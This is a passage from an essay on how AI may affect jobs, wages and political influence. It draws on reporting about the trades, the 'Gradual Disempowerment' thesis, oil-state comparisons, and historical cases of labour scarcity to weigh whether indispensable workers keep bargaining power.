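Demand for hands-on work looks healthy. *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026) reports that the construction of AI data centres has made skilled tradespeople hard to hire, and that employers are turning to schools, apprenticeships and staffing firms. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites official projections of growing demand for electricians, home care aides and cooks through 2035. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people already giving up office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades, sometimes making sacrifices to do so.

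In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if it pushes a larger share of workers into physical jobs. The payroll figures may reflect such a shift among young workers, but less exposed jobs are not necessarily manual, and Smith's figures suggest the opposite shift for the workforce as a whole. The best early warning would be a fall in the wages of plumbers and care aides as office workers moved into those jobs.

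### Losing influence without losing every job

People could keep their wages and still lose their say in what happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting to. They write that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't work without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second reason because we have never seen what happens when these systems don't need people.

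Kulveit and colleagues' clearest example is the state, which needs its citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. If most tax came from the profits of AI companies, other states might also become less answerable to their citizens.

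No one has to plan this. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government that falls behind in AI worries about its rivals. Remedies can also make matters worse. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend entirely on the state instead of on employers, and the state no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

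The oil comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is one of the most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Voters also support pensioners and children, who contribute little to production. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these people live in countries that need the work of almost everybody else, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

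Software-only AI could replace human work in culture, since software can write, compose and keep people company. It could also do much of the work of government, including drafting laws, assessing taxes and advising the minister who gives final approval. It could not police a street or arrest anyone without people or machines to do it, so rulers would still need police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. However, AI surveillance could let a smaller force control a larger population.

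Where a government's tax revenue comes from depends on who earns the income. In the example where office workers crowd into manual jobs, everyone is employed, but workers' share of income falls from three-quarters to a third. A government would then have good reason to worry more about the owners of machinery than about wage earners. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore be well advanced while every fit adult still had a job.

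### Whether indispensable workers have power

One view is that people who do physical work would keep their influence if AI were only software, because they could strike. Unlimited cognitive work from AI would make their labour more valuable, so each day of a strike would cost more. They would also have influence as voters, taxpayers and relatives of the police. On this view, gradual disempowerment could weaken people's influence but not end it until robots take over physical work.

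The other answer follows from Mohseni's point that suppliers who can replace one another have little bargaining power. If millions of former office workers want manual jobs, employers can easily replace a striking labourer, though not an experienced high-voltage engineer, at least until AI can talk a beginner through repairs. In the Gulf states, foreign workers have almost no political rights and can usually be sent home, even though they do most of the manual work and the economy would stop without them.

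History supports both sides. After the Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people, workers were scarce. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351, but they rose anyway, and serfdom faded over the following century or so. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe in the centuries that followed, but landlords there bound peasants more tightly to the land. Scarcity gave lords reason both to pay more and to use force, and the outcome depended on whether peasants could leave and whether anyone would stop them.

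By that standard, electricians in a democracy with strong unions are well placed. They can vote, organise and change employers, and the expansion of AI makes their work more valuable. People whose only skills are in office work would lose much of their bargaining power, even if physical work still needed people for another 50 years. Their influence would depend on the votes they already have, and on whether manual workers used their leverage to help everyone or only to raise their own pay.
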